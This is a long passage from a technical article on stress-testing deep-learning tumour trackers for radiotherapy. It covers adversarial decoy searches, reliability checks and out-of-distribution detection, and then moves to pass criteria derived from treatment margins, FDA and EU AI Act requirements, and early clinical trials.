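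The ability to find failures is a better argument for adversarial testing than the threat of sabotage. An attack searches for bad cases, which a random sample might not contain, and can expose reliance on the wrong features. For example, a tester can allow changes only in the ribs and measure how far the estimated tumour position moves. If a change of two grey levels in ribs well away from the tumour shifts the estimate by 5 mm, the network is sensitive to ribs. Moving the ribs in a DRR can then show whether this sensitivity causes errors with realistic anatomy.

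In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues consider full access to a particular hospital's neural network unrealistic. They still think attacks with full access are useful for understanding a network and studying the worst case.

They also show that a single robustness score means little. All 16 earlier studies of chest X-ray software that they reviewed used only one collection of images, and nine tested only one type of network. Some had reported that attacks succeeded every time. In their own tests, with three collections, seven networks and 18 diseases, the results changed with the images, the network, the attack and the measure, and some networks resisted the attacks well. Winter and colleagues found a similar problem in research on object detectors, where studies use such different data, measures and limits on pixel changes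 that nobody can compare their results fairly.

The strength of the attack matters most when a network appears to pass. Ghamizi and colleagues criticise earlier studies for using too few steps and too small a range of changes. A failed attack shows only that that search found nothing, so a claim about the worst case needs several kinds of attack with increasing numbers of steps. Strength and variety also matter when attacks are used in training as a defence. Winter and colleagues obtained the most robust detectors by training on a mixture of strong attacks with different aims rather than on any one of them.

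For a tumour tracker, the most relevant search would optimise a decoy instead of individual pixels. Software varies a sphere's two image coordinates, diameter and contrast within anatomically possible limits to find the combination that moves the tracker's estimate furthest. The search needs only the network's output, not its internal values. At the 10 milliseconds per image that Mylonas and colleagues report, running the network on 1,000 candidates would take about ten seconds, plus the time to create the images. A doctor could then judge whether a real vessel or nodule could look like the worst decoy.

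## Detecting an unreliable position and stopping the beam

A tracker that has lost the tumour can report either no position or a wrong one. If it reports no position, the machine can pause the beam, which usually only delays treatment. A wrong position is more dangerous when the beam follows the estimate, because the machine moves the beam off the tumour and onto healthy tissue, and nothing in the output triggers a pause.

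Neural networks are prone to the more dangerous failure. Li and colleagues point out that an ordinary network gives no measure of uncertainty with its prediction. In *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation*, Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan (2025) took a network that outlines lung tumours and ran it on CT scans of patients with kidney cancer and of people with a healthy pancreas. The network still outlined a lung tumour in about two thirds of these scans. A tracker therefore needs a separate check on whether each position is fit to use.

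### False acceptances and false alarms

Most checks give each position a reliability score and accept it if the score is above a threshold. They can make two kinds of mistake:

- A false acceptance lets through a position whose error exceeds the tolerance.
- A false alarm rejects a position that was within tolerance.

Raising the threshold reduces false acceptances but causes more false alarms. In the invented example below, the tracker is out of tolerance in 100 of 1,000 images, and the beam pauses for every rejected image.

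| Threshold | False acceptances | False alarms | Coverage | Wrong among accepted | Treatment time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 100% | 10% | 1.0 × |
| Low | 40 | 40 | 90% | 4.4% | 1.1 × |
| Medium | 10 | 160 | 75% | 1.3% | 1.3 × |
| High | 2 | 402 | 50% | 0.4% | 2.0 × |

Raising the threshold from medium to high prevents eight false acceptances but causes 242 more false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends partly on how a longer treatment affects the patient. A prostate, for example, drifts further with time.

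Real machines also take time to stop and restart. Li and colleagues describe a Hitachi proton system that keeps the beam on only while an implanted marker is within 2 mm of its planned position. Early evaluations found that this made treatments 1.22 to 1.72 times as long. One team measured a delay of 119.5 milliseconds before the beam switched off. A tumour moving at 20 mm per second travels 2.4 mm in that time, so the beam can briefly miss it even with a perfect check.

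Pausing the beam helps if the tumour soon comes back into view, as it does when it disappears behind the liver at each deep breath. But if bone hides the tumour at one gantry angle and the gantry stops along with the beam, the next image will be just as poor, and the hospital will need another way to finish the treatment.

### Selecting patients before treatment

In *Simultaneous object detection and segmentation for patient-specific markerless lung tumor tracking*, Huang, Kurz and colleagues (2023) tried to identify unsuitable patients from the planning CT. They trained a general network on DRRs from a public collection of chest scans, then ran it on one front-view DRR from each of 97 lung patients in Munich. The network drew a box around the predicted tumour. The team scored the box by intersection over union, the area it shared with the correct box divided by the total area the two boxes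 covered. Patients with a score above 0.2 passed.

The team then retrained the network for each patient on that patient's DRR and tested it on ten more DRRs, one for each breathing phase of a 4D-CT. They used 13 high-scoring patients to choose the training settings and kept 84 for the test. They counted tracking as successful if the average Dice score between the predicted and correct boxes was above 0.6.

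| Test patients | Number | Successfully tracked | Mean error of tumour centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 37 | 37 | 2.6 mm |
| Rejected | 47 | 32 | 11.0 mm |
| All, without selection | 84 | 69 | about 7 mm |

The check accepted 50 of 97 patients, counting the 13 used for the settings. It rejected all 15 test patients in whom tracking failed (mean error 29.2 mm), but also 32 of the 69 who could have been tracked, a false-alarm rate of 46%. The median error of the box's centre was 2.3 mm in accepted patients and 2.7 mm in all 84 test patients, so the check helped mainly by avoiding a few very large failures.

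The absence of failures among accepted patients is weaker evidence than it looks, because Huang and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.2 after seeing where failures occurred in the same 84 patients. Even if they had chosen it beforehand, 37 successes in 37 patients would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 9%. All the images were DRRs, and the hospital took the two CT scans one right after the other, so the test included hardly any change in anatomy.

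Selection also affected the comparison with template matching. The network was significantly more accurate in the accepted patients, but not across all 84 patients. Developers who report only accepted patients should therefore also state how many they rejected and how the tracker performed in those patients.

A related method, in *Predicting successful clinical candidates for fiducial‐free lung tumor tracking*, uses a network to sort tumours on DRRs into trackable and untrackable, and is intended to spare CyberKnife patients a separate test session. Serpa, Brandt and colleagues (2025), in *Megavoltage intrafraction monitoring and position uncertainty in gimbaled markerless dynamic tumor tracking*, describe a rule for the Vero that allows markerless tracking only if the system detects the tumour in at least 70% of images taken just before treatment. Their hospital also prepares a breath-hold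 plan in case tracking fails.

### Predicting reliability image by image

Patient selection cannot catch a problem that arises during treatment. In *Evaluation of the reliability of markerless tumor tracking*, Nguyen, Luce and colleagues (2026) built a model that assesses the reliability of each position separately. They ran the template-matching tracker RapidTrack on ordinary single-energy images and bone-suppressed dual-energy images of a chest phantom and 20 lung patients.

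Their model is a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum X of several measurements into a probability that the position is reliable:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−X))

The measurements are the strength of the best match, how far that match stands out from its surroundings, and the speed of the estimate in each image direction. How far the match stands out had the most influence. Further terms let the weights differ between phantom and patient. A position counted as reliable if it was within 2 mm of the reference position.

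The team trained the model on the phantom and 17 patients, leaving out one dataset at a time for validation, and set the threshold to reject 95% of unreliable positions. The published counts for those 17 patients give these results:

| | Single-energy | Dual-energy |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 4,039 | 4,039 |
| Coverage before the check | 91% | 93% |
| Wrong positions before the check | 16.0% | 19.5% |
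| Reliable positions accepted | 58.9% | 65.7% |
| Coverage after the check | 46% | 50% |
| Wrong positions among those accepted | 1.6% | 1.9% |

The check removed most errors but halved the coverage. If the beam paused for every missing or rejected position, treatment would take about twice as long. Dual-energy imaging made good positions easier to recognise but did not produce more of them (3,031 compared with 3,102).

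Rejecting 95% of unreliable positions protects some patients much better than others. In the group with the poorest single-energy tracking, 10 of the 110 positions the model accepted were wrong (9%). In the group with the best tracking, 4 of 1,155 were wrong (0.3%). The threshold was equally strict for both groups, but the first group had far more wrong positions to reject.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested the model on three patients whose data they had kept out of training. In the patient with good tracking, it accepted 86% of reliable single-energy positions and 90% of reliable dual-energy ones. In the patient with poor tracking, it accepted only 12% and 22%, respectively, so treatment would hardly have progressed.

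The reference positions are a weakness. Nobody knew the true positions of the patients' tumours, so the team used the tracker's own output as the reference, after smoothing it with a Kalman filter and having two reviewers check the result by eye. If the tracker had steadily followed the wrong structure, the smoothed path would have followed it too, and only the reviewers could have noticed. The team also took the patient images after treatment, so the images lacked scatter from the treatment beam.

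Most neural networks do not produce a match score, but a developer could calculate something similar from a network's output, such as how much stronger the response is in the selected region than in the next strongest region.

### Uncertainty from the network itself

Another approach is to run the network several times with small random changes and measure how much the results differ. Monte Carlo dropout does this by randomly switching off some of the network's units on each pass. *Enhancing online adaptive radiotherapy with uncertainty based segmentation error and out-of-distribution detection* (Van Lente, Pluim and colleagues, 2026) tested it with 50 passes per image on a network that outlines the prostate, bladder and rectum on MR-linac scans.

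They calculated two measures for each pixel. Predictive entropy describes how undecided the average prediction is:

H = −Σ p̄_c log p̄_c

where p̄_c is the average probability of class c, such as prostate or background. Mutual information is H minus the average entropy of the individual passes. Suppose two passes both give a pixel a 50% chance of being prostate. Entropy is high at 0.69, but mutual information is zero because the passes agree that the pixel is ambiguous. If one pass gives 90% and the other 10%, entropy is still 0.69 but mutual information rises to 0.37. The network's answer now depends on which units happen to be active, which is typical of images unlike those in training.

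In scans from ten test patients, at least 70% of wrongly classified pixels had an entropy above 0.10, while at least 97% of correctly classified pixels had an entropy of 0.05 or below. Entropy therefore helps identify misclassified pixels, but up to 30% of them had an entropy of 0.10 or below.

Van Lente and colleagues also report a Dice score of 0.87 for prostate pixels rated certain and 0.06 for those rated uncertain, at an entropy threshold of 0.36. Much of that difference comes from how they calculated entropy. They calculated it separately for each class as −p log p, where p is the predicted probability of that class. With natural logarithms, this exceeds 0.36 only when p is between about 0.30 and 0.45. The network usually assigns pixels in that range to another class, so almost none can count as correctly identified prostate.

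To test the detection of unfamiliar images, the team used scans of ten healthy volunteers taken with a different MRI contrast. Average mutual information separated the volunteers' scans perfectly from the patients', but the test was easy and used only one unfamiliar dataset, which differed in both contrast and anatomy.

Dropout also takes time. At the speed of the prostate tracker by Mylonas and colleagues, running 50 passes in sequence would take the whole 500 milliseconds allowed for real-time tracking. Running the passes in parallel or using fewer would reduce the delay.

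An entropy value is also hard for treatment staff to interpret. *Dynamic uncertainty-level assessment framework for real-time needle tracking in CT-guided surgical environments* expresses uncertainty on a scale from 0% to 100% and can map that scale to an expected error of 0 to 10 mm. For a tumour tracker, the developer could calculate the tumour's centre on every pass and report the spread in millimetres. The developer would need to check the spread against real errors, because all 50 passes might locate the tumour at the same decoy.

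### Detecting unfamiliar images

A detector of unfamiliar images checks the input image rather than the estimated position. In *Random forest-based out-of-distribution detection for robust lung cancer auto-segmentation* (2025), a study of 920 CT scans, Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan took the internal features that their network computed around each predicted tumour and passed them to a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. The forest had been trained on both lung cancer scans and unfamiliar ones.

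They set the threshold to accept 95% of lung cancer scans and measured the share of unfamiliar scans it also accepted. They call this the false-positive rate, because "positive" here means familiar.

| Unfamiliar scans | Random forest | Network's own confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chest, pulmonary embolism | 18.3% | 37.0% |
| Chest, negative for COVID-19 | 27.7% | 53.3% |
| Abdomen, kidney cancer | 0.1% | 12.3% |
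| Abdomen, healthy pancreas | 0.7% | 14.3% |

The random forest's rates were similar in Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan's larger study of 2,232 scans, at 15.2% and 25.5% for the chest scans and almost zero for the abdominal ones. Each forest was trained on the same kind of unfamiliar scan it was tested on. They recommend combining several forests when the kind is unknown, which raised the rates for the chest scans to 19.9% and 32.7%.

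Chest scans are harder to flag because their features overlap with those of the training scans. To illustrate the effect of overlap, suppose familiar images have normally distributed scores and the threshold accepts 95% of them. If a change in the images shifts the scores by 1 SD towards the threshold, the detector still accepts 74%. It accepts 36% after a shift of 2 SDs and 0.04% after a shift of 5 SDs. Rejecting most of the images shifted by 1 SD would also mean rejecting many familiar ones.

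Small structures make the overlap worse. When the predicted tumour was smaller than about 4.3 cm³ (a sphere 2 cm across), the combined forests missed 69% of the embolism scans and 54% of the COVID-negative ones. They missed none of the abdominal scans with equally small predictions.

In tumour tracking, the change is mostly of this harder kind. The patient, machine and body part are usually right, but the tumour has moved relative to the ribs or a vessel lies beside it. The image may hardly differ from the training images even though the tracker is wrong. A change in brightness, on the other hand, can make an image look unfamiliar without affecting the estimate. Detectors of unfamiliar images therefore need testing against tracking error as well as against labels that mark images as familiar or unfamiliar.

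A false-alarm rate of 5% may be acceptable for one CT scan per patient, but with a tracker that checks ten images a second, the same rate would interrupt treatment about once every two seconds.

### Cross-checks on the position

Two X-ray views at right angles both show the tumour's head–foot position, so software can compare the two estimates and reject them if they differ too much. If the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with an SD of 1 mm, a limit of 3 mm would cause false alarms in about 3% of image pairs. The comparison misses a decoy at the same head–foot position as the tumour.

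Comparing two outputs from the same network is a much weaker check. Huang and colleagues' network produces both a box and an outline, but their software deletes any part of the outline not connected to the box, so some of the agreement between the two is automatic.

Limits on speed and position are easy to add. The planning 4D-CT shows roughly where the tumour can go, and a speed limit of 40 mm per second would allow 4 mm of movement between images at ten images a second. This would reject a sudden 20 mm jump to a decoy. But if the estimate stayed on the decoy, its next movement would be small enough to pass, so the software has to compare each new estimate with the last accepted position. The distance allowed from that position grows with time and would reach 20 mm after half a second, so the tracker needs to find the tumour again by some other means before the beam restarts. Neither limit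 catches a slow drift or an estimate that has frozen in a plausible place.

Markers on the patient's skin offer a separate signal, but *Feasibility of a real‐time dual energy markerless monitoring of lung tumors* notes that their relation to the tumour can drift during a treatment session.

### An independent second imager

Serpa and colleagues used the treatment beam itself to image ten lung patients during treatment on a Vero. A detector behind the patient recorded about three images a second, without extra radiation. These images show the tumour and the edges of the beam together, so a check based on them can also reveal delays and calibration faults, which a check on the tracker's input would miss.

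Such a check would be useful because the Vero predicts the tumour's position from breathing, using a relation measured before treatment. It can compare its predictions with X-ray images automatically only if staff prepare reference images at every gantry angle. They often skip this step because it takes time and adds radiation dose. Without the reference images, staff have to watch the X-ray images themselves, and the machine cannot stop the beam automatically.

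The team processed 34,070 images afterwards and found that misalignment exceeded 3 mm sideways 5.6% of the time and along the body 10.4% of the time. In one patient's session, the beam and tumour moved out of step, and the root-mean-square error reached 7.0 mm during one treatment field. This was a real fault, because tracking the tumour by hand gave similar average errors for that patient.

The second imager's software matched hand tracking to within about 1.8 mm on average, but in one image it locked onto the spine and was 13.7 mm off. Bone often covered the tumour, and the metal leaves that shape the beam hid it completely in about a quarter of the segments of the more complex fields. A missing position from the second imager therefore cannot count as agreement. Disagreement does not always mean the tracker is wrong, either. In the patient whose tumour moved 45 mm, the average misalignment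 along the body was 3.5 mm when measured by the second imager's software and 2.5 mm when measured by hand.

### Adding the detector to a stress test

A stress test should run the detector on every altered image, with the threshold fixed beforehand, and report the failures the detector missed beside the tracker's error. The results below are invented and are for 1,000 images at each rotation, with a tolerance of 5 mm.

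| Rotation | Positions out of tolerance | Missed by the detector | False alarms | Wrong among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 5 | 4 | 50 | 0.4% |
| 4° | 30 | 20 | 60 | 2.2% |
| 6° | 120 | 60 | 90 | 7.1% |
| 8° | 300 | 15 | 200 | 2.9% |
| 12° | 700 | 1 | 250 | 2.0% |

The tracker alone performs worst at 12 degrees, but the combined system is most dangerous at 6 degrees, where the tracker already fails often and the images still look familiar enough to pass the reliability check. A test with only normal and extreme images would miss this peak, so the test severities need to be closely spaced around the point where the tracker starts to fail.

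The tester should also report missed failures for each patient and count how many occur in a row. The search for the worst decoy can include the detector by looking for the sphere that moves the estimated position furthest while the detector still accepts it.

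## Pass criteria and the steps from laboratory to patient

A stress test can show whether a tracker is safe enough only if the hospital has already decided how large an error it will accept. That limit depends on the treatment the tracker will guide, including the margin around the tumour, how steeply the dose falls beyond it and how quickly the machine responds.

### From the margin to a tolerance

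This example uses an imaginary lung tracker on a standard linac. The patient breathes freely, and the multileaf collimator (MLC), a set of movable metal leaves that shapes the beam, follows the tumour. The beam pauses whenever the tracker outputs no position. The margin is 5 mm.

The margin has to cover every source of error. Suppose that outlining, calibration and everything else apart from the tracker have a systematic SD of 1.0 mm and a random SD of 1.5 mm, already corrected for the small number of fractions. The van Herk formula then leaves room for a tracker with Σ = 1.0 mm and σ = 1.4 mm:

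2.5 √(1.0² + 1.0²) + 0.7 √(1.5² + 1.4²) ≈ 5.0 mm

Delay uses up part of the tracker's share. If a tumour moves regularly through a distance D with each breath of duration T, a delay of τ causes an error of up to

D sin(πτ / T)

If a tumour moves through 20 mm and each breath lasts four seconds, a delay of 100 milliseconds causes an error of up to 1.6 mm, 200 milliseconds up to 3.1 mm and 500 milliseconds up to 7.7 mm. Developers therefore usually predict the tumour's position slightly ahead of time. If the combined random errors can have an SD of 1.4 mm and the prediction errors have an SD of 0.8 mm, the random errors in reading the images can have an SD of only √(1.4² − 0.8²) ≈ 1.1 mm. Combining these image-reading errors with the systematic SD of 1.0 mm gives a total SD of about 1.5 mm, so the tolerance for tests on recorded or synthetic images is that 95% of errors in each direction should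 be within 3 mm.

A tracker could meet this limit and still need too wide a margin. With a systematic SD of 1.5 mm and almost no scatter, its 95th percentile would be the same, but the total margin would have to be 5.7 mm. Each patient's mean error therefore needs a second limit, and 2 mm, twice the permitted systematic SD, is reasonable. Rare large errors need a third limit, for example that no error above 5 mm may last longer than one second.

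A steep dose gradient near a sensitive organ can require a stricter limit on tracking error. With the typical fall-off assumed in the van Herk formula (σₚ = 3.2 mm), the dose changes by about 3% of the prescribed dose per millimetre at the 95% dose level, but by 12.5% per millimetre at the steepest point. If the spinal cord lies at that point, a constant error of 2 mm towards it adds about 25% of the prescribed dose. A doctor who would accept an extra 10% could tolerate a constant error of only 0.8 mm. The hospital would then need a better tracker or another treatment method for that patient. The dose falls more gradually in lung tissue, so physicists should take the gradient from the patient's own plan.

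The team has to fix all these limits before testing, because once it has seen the errors, it can nearly always find a limit that its tracker meets. The same applies to the required severities, the rules for excluding images and the threshold for rejecting a position.

### The 500-millisecond limit

The main professional guidance on this kind of treatment is the Task Group 264 report on the safe use of MLC tracking (AAPM, 2020). The task group treats 500 milliseconds as the ideal upper limit for the system's delay. But physicists who commissioned a Radixact measured a delay of about 630 milliseconds, in a single measurement, while it followed implanted markers. The manufacturer's tolerance was 1.5 seconds.

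A system that meets the 500-millisecond limit can still be too slow to track some tumours accurately. In the lung example above, a 500-millisecond delay without prediction causes errors larger than the margin, whereas a prostate drifting at 0.2 mm per second moves only 0.1 mm in that time. Hospitals should therefore calculate the acceptable delay from the tumour's speed and use 500 milliseconds as an upper bound.

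Chrystall, Stewart and colleagues applied this limit to a prostate system in *Experimental investigation of real-time 3D beam's eye view image-guided radiotherapy*. The system uses a neural network to find gold markers in images made by the treatment beam. They required accuracy within 2 mm in each direction and a delay of no more than 500 milliseconds. In a pelvic phantom, the 5th and 95th percentiles of the errors lay between −1.2 and 1.3 mm, so the system passed, although it would have failed a 1 mm limit. The delay was 300 ± 100 milliseconds. If the delays were normally distributed, about one in forty would exceed 500 milliseconds.

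### Choosing which stresses to test and combine

Chrystall and colleagues used a failure mode and effects analysis to choose their experiments. In this kind of analysis, a team of doctors, physicists and other staff lists everything that could go wrong. They score each failure for how likely it is, how much harm it would do and how hard it would be to notice. They then multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number.

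The team found 46 possible failures. The main causes of the high-risk ones were the algorithm's limitations and errors, human error, and markers hidden behind the collimator leaves. The team estimated that screening patients, training staff and formalising the workflow reduced the risk numbers of the ten highest-ranked failures by an average of 43%, but these numbers are based on judgements, not measured failure rates. The list is still a sensible starting point for a stress test because it includes failures that someone looking only at the network would miss.

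The number of possible combinations grows quickly. A tester can simulate seven of the stresses in the protocol below together in DRRs: offset, rotation, separate movement of tumour and bones, noise, scatter, metal and decoys. With three levels of each, there are 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations. Three methods reduce the work:

- Test stresses that have a common cause. In a large patient, fewer photons reach the detector and more of them are scattered, so noise and scatter get worse together. A deep breath in can lower the contrast and move the tumour behind the liver.
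- Use a pairwise design, in which every level of one stress occurs at least once with every level of each other stress. For seven stresses at three levels, 15 combinations are enough. The design can miss a failure that needs three particular stresses at once.
- Look for stresses that make each other worse. If two stresses act independently, their added variances should add up. Suppose the SD of the errors is 1.1 mm normally, 1.4 mm with noise and 1.5 mm with scatter. Both together should give √(1.4² + 1.5² − 1.1²) ≈ 1.7 mm. A measured SD of 3 mm would show that the combination needs testing in finer steps.

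### A protocol for the imaginary lung tracker

The pass levels below follow from the 5 mm margin and the other assumptions above, so a hospital with a different margin or machine would need different numbers. The tracker has to pass for each patient separately. Where the table gives a 95th percentile, the limits on mean error and long excursions also apply.

| Stress | Range and steps | Source of the true position | Measure | Pass level | If the tracker fails |
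|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient offset | 0, 2, 5, 8, 10 and 15 mm along each axis | DRRs from a CT taken on another day | 95th-percentile error | 3 mm, for offsets up to 10 mm | Retrain on a wider range |
| Patient rotation | 0, 1, 3, 5 and 8° around each axis | DRRs from a CT taken on another day | 95th-percentile error | 3 mm, for rotations up to 5° | Restrict use to patients whose rotation staff can correct |
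| Tumour and bones moved separately | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 12 mm | DRRs, then a phantom with fixed ribs | Share of the movement that appears in the estimate | At least 90% for the tumour, at most 10% for the bones | Retrain with separate movements |
| Lower imaging dose | 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of the normal dose | Recorded images with markers masked out | Shift from the full-dose estimate | 95% of shifts below 1 mm at half the dose | Restrict use to a higher minimum dose |
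| Scatter from the treatment beam | Fields of 2, 4, 6 and 10 cm, with 0, 5 and 10 cm of added plastic | Moving phantom | 95th-percentile error | 3 mm, for all field and body sizes in use | Add a beam hold while each image is taken |
| Metal | 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the tumour covered | DRRs with simulated implants | 95th-percentile error and coverage | 3 mm up to 25% covered, no position at 100% | Restrict use by patient or gantry angle |
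| Decoy | 0.5, 1 and 2 times the tumour's contrast, 10, 20 and 40 mm away | Sphere placed in the CT before computing the DRR | Capture rate | Below 1% for a decoy like the tumour | Retrain, and add a beam hold after sudden jumps |
| Different imager | Two linacs of each model | One phantom moved between machines | Difference in mean error | 0.5 mm | Restrict use to machines that pass |
| Later treatment day | Every fraction | Markers, during silent running | 95th-percentile error | 3 mm in every fraction | Retrain on a new CT |
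| Speed and delay | Recorded breathing at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 times its speed | Moving phantom, tracked live | 95th-percentile error when the beam responds | 3.4 mm | Add a beam hold above a set speed |
| Combined: deep breath in, half the dose, beam on | Three points between half and full inhalation | Moving phantom with a liver | 95th-percentile error and coverage | 3 mm, or no position | Add a beam hold near full inhalation |
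| Combined: large patient, largest field, half the dose | 5 and 10 cm of added plastic | Moving phantom | 95th-percentile error and coverage | 3 mm, with 80% coverage | Restrict use by body size |
| Combined: tumour shifted relative to bones, with a decoy nearby | Shifts of 4 and 8 mm, decoy at 10 and 20 mm | DRRs | Capture rate and pull | Capture below 1%, pull below 0.1 | Retrain, or exclude patients with similar anatomy |

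The limit in the live test is 3.4 mm because that test includes prediction errors. Coverage of 80% would lengthen treatment by about a quarter.

The tracker's reliability check runs throughout the protocol with a fixed threshold. At every severity, including those beyond the required range, no more than 1% of accepted positions may be off by more than 5 mm. The tracker may therefore stop working under extreme conditions, but it may not report wrong positions without warning.

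The response to a failure should match its cause. Retraining helps if the training data had too little variation, but not if scatter has destroyed the information in the image. Restricting use works only if staff can recognise the excluded patients in advance. A beam hold helps only with brief problems that the reliability check detects. After retraining, the tester has to run the whole protocol again on fresh images, because images that guided the retraining are no longer an independent test.

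### What regulators require

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including their software. In January 2025 it published draft guidance on AI-enabled device software. According to the FDA's summary, the draft recommends what to include in an application to market such a device and how to manage the device from design to maintenance.

The guidance is still a draft. The FDA put its completion on the second-priority list in *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency has since moved it to the top-priority list for fiscal 2027. Even the final version will not be binding, because guidance documents "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities", according to an FDA statement quoted by the law firm Knobbe Martens.

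Under Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, which is binding law, high-risk AI systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently throughout their life. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, developers must declare a system's accuracy in the instructions for use, and the system should withstand errors and faults. The required cybersecurity measures cover adversarial examples, so the law covers attacks with altered images as well as ordinary disturbances.

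A tracker that steers or pauses a treatment beam would almost certainly count as high-risk. The Act puts AI in this category if it is a safety component of a medical device, or is itself such a device, and the device needs assessment by an outside body. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for medical devices and other products covered by EU product-safety law.

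Their final scope is also uncertain. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product laws give equivalent protection, and in those cases it may limit parts of the AI Act, including Article 15. Taylor Wessing (2026), another law firm, describes a separate proposal from December 2025 to make the medical device rules the main framework.

The FDA guidance and the AI Act both cover many kinds of device. Neither specifies tests like those in the protocol or sets a maximum rotation, noise level or tracking error for tumour trackers. Under the second paragraph of the Act's Article 15, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) interprets the article as requiring resilience against disruptions to performance, and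 aims to inform the standards that will define this in practice. Those standards are late, which is one reason the EU gives for the postponement. For now, developers and hospitals have to choose the tests and justify the limits themselves.

### Retesting after an update

A software update can make a tracker better on average but worse for some patients. Suppose the old version fails in 10 of 100 patients and the new one in 8. If 5 of those 8 passed with the old version, the update has caused 5 new failures that are not visible in the totals. Testers should therefore keep a fixed set of stressed images, run both versions on it and list the patients whose results got worse.

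How much to repeat depends on the change:

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New network design or training method | Whole protocol |
| New patient, same training method | Short check with normal images, an offset, added noise and a decoy |
| New imager or image-processing software | Imaging dose, scatter, different imager, delay |
| New threshold for rejecting positions | Recalculate the results from stored outputs |
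| Narrower margin | Derive new limits and apply them to the stored errors |
| New tumour site | Whole protocol, with new limits |

In the US, a manufacturer can agree on future updates with the regulator in advance. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is final guidance on how to do this. The plan describes the intended changes and how the manufacturer will assess them. For a tracker, it could name the stress tests and pass levels that every new version must meet. Once the plan is authorised, the manufacturer can release changes that stay within it without a new application for each one.

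In the EU, an update can bring an older tracker under the AI Act. Systems on the market before 2 August 2028 generally have to comply only if they later undergo "significant changes in their designs". Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.

Rules about updates are hard to apply to patient-specific trackers, because each patient gets a newly trained network even when the software version stays the same. The short check in the table is meant to find networks that have not trained properly.

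### From phantom to patient

A tracker that passes its laboratory tests can enter clinical use in four steps:

1. *Phantom.* The team delivers complete treatments to a moving phantom, including pauses and restarts.
2. *Silent running.* The tracker runs during real treatments, but the beam does not depend on its output.
3. *Treatment with markers as a check.* The tracker guides or pauses the beam, and a separate marker-based measurement can overrule it.
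4. *Markerless treatment.* Patients no longer need markers, but the reliability check stays in place, if possible together with a second imaging method.

The third step can reveal problems that silent running cannot, because staff and machine now act on the tracker's output. A false alarm, for example, interrupts treatment and may lead staff to move a patient who was in the right place. The team should set the criteria for moving to the next step in advance and keep the software unchanged within each step.

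Testing anatomy trackers before clinical use predates the current generation of neural networks. *First clinical implementation of real-time, real anatomy tracking and radiation beam control* describes an MRI-guided system that deforms an outline to fit each new image and stops the beam if the anatomy leaves a set boundary. Before using it on patients, the team checked the geometric accuracy of the images, the tracking error, the delay and the delivered dose, and developed a clinical workflow. These checks cover normal operation well but do not include graded noise, unfamiliar anatomy or decoys.

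### Beam-view tracking in Sydney

The system that Chrystall and colleagues tested in a phantom has since moved into clinical use. It uses deep learning only to find implanted markers, so it is not markerless. The phantom tests used four movement paths recorded from patients and progressed from open fields to realistic plans in which the collimator leaves often hide the markers. *Leveraging deep learning to enable real-time beam-view image-guided radiotherapy* (Chrystall, 2026) also describes developing quality checks for each patient before treatment. These checks are useful because each plan hides the markers at different moments.

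*Beam-view tracking is safe, feasible and reduces imaging dose* (Booth, Chrystall and colleagues, 2026) reports on the first 14 prostate patients, recruited between March and September 2025. Staff stopped the beam and repositioned the patient when the prostate was more than 2 mm out of place for longer than a set time of 5 to 20 seconds. The team compared the tracked positions with positions calculated from kV and treatment-beam images together.

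A wait of up to 20 seconds is reasonable for slow prostate drift, but a lung patient would take about five breaths in that time. Evidence on safety is also still limited. The team assessed early outcomes in the first 12 patients three months after treatment. Even if none of the 12 had suffered a serious complication, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would extend to 26%.

### Trials of markerless tracking

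The MAGIK trial in Melbourne is comparing markerless tracking with implanted markers in lung patients. The University of Sydney's *Markerless Image Guidance Using Intrafraction Kilovoltage X-ray Imaging* lists 30 planned patients, a start date of May 2023 and an expected end in December 2028. The trial was still recruiting in May 2026. The registry entry does not state whether the software uses deep learning or what tests it had to pass first. This kind of evidence accumulates slowly, with 30 patients planned over five and a half years, so testers need DRRs and phantoms to cover rare conditions.

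The University of Sydney's *A Master Trial Assessing the Technical Feasibility* is a broader trial, designed to test several real-time methods under one protocol in 40 patients with tumours at any of nine sites. The methods may track markers or the anatomy itself, using kV images, treatment-beam images or the body surface. Many build on images from LEARN, the Sydney project that produced the liver tracker that had geometric misses in half of its ten fractions. The trial can pause or drop a method that does not meet its requirements.

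The trial has three criteria. Staff should be able to complete every planned fraction with the method, the beam should hit the tumour accurately in at least 85% of fractions, and there should be no unexpected acute side effects above grade 3. The second criterion is suitable for a first feasibility trial but too lenient for routine use. If 85% of fractions are accurate and misses occur independently, the chance that all five fractions of a treatment are accurate is 0.85⁵ ≈ 0.44, so more than half the patients would have at least one inaccurate fraction. The 40 patients are also spread over several methods and nine sites, so the trial can provide little evidence about any one combination of method and site.

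### First clinical use without markers

Markerless deep-learning software has already tracked lung tumours during treatment at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. *Intrafractional Markerless Lung Tumor Tracking*, by Fu, Zhang and colleagues, describes 15 patients who held their breath while the beam was on. The software combined a target-isolating network with template matching, a method the group had earlier tested in patients with implanted beacons. The abstract does not report any stress tests before clinical use.

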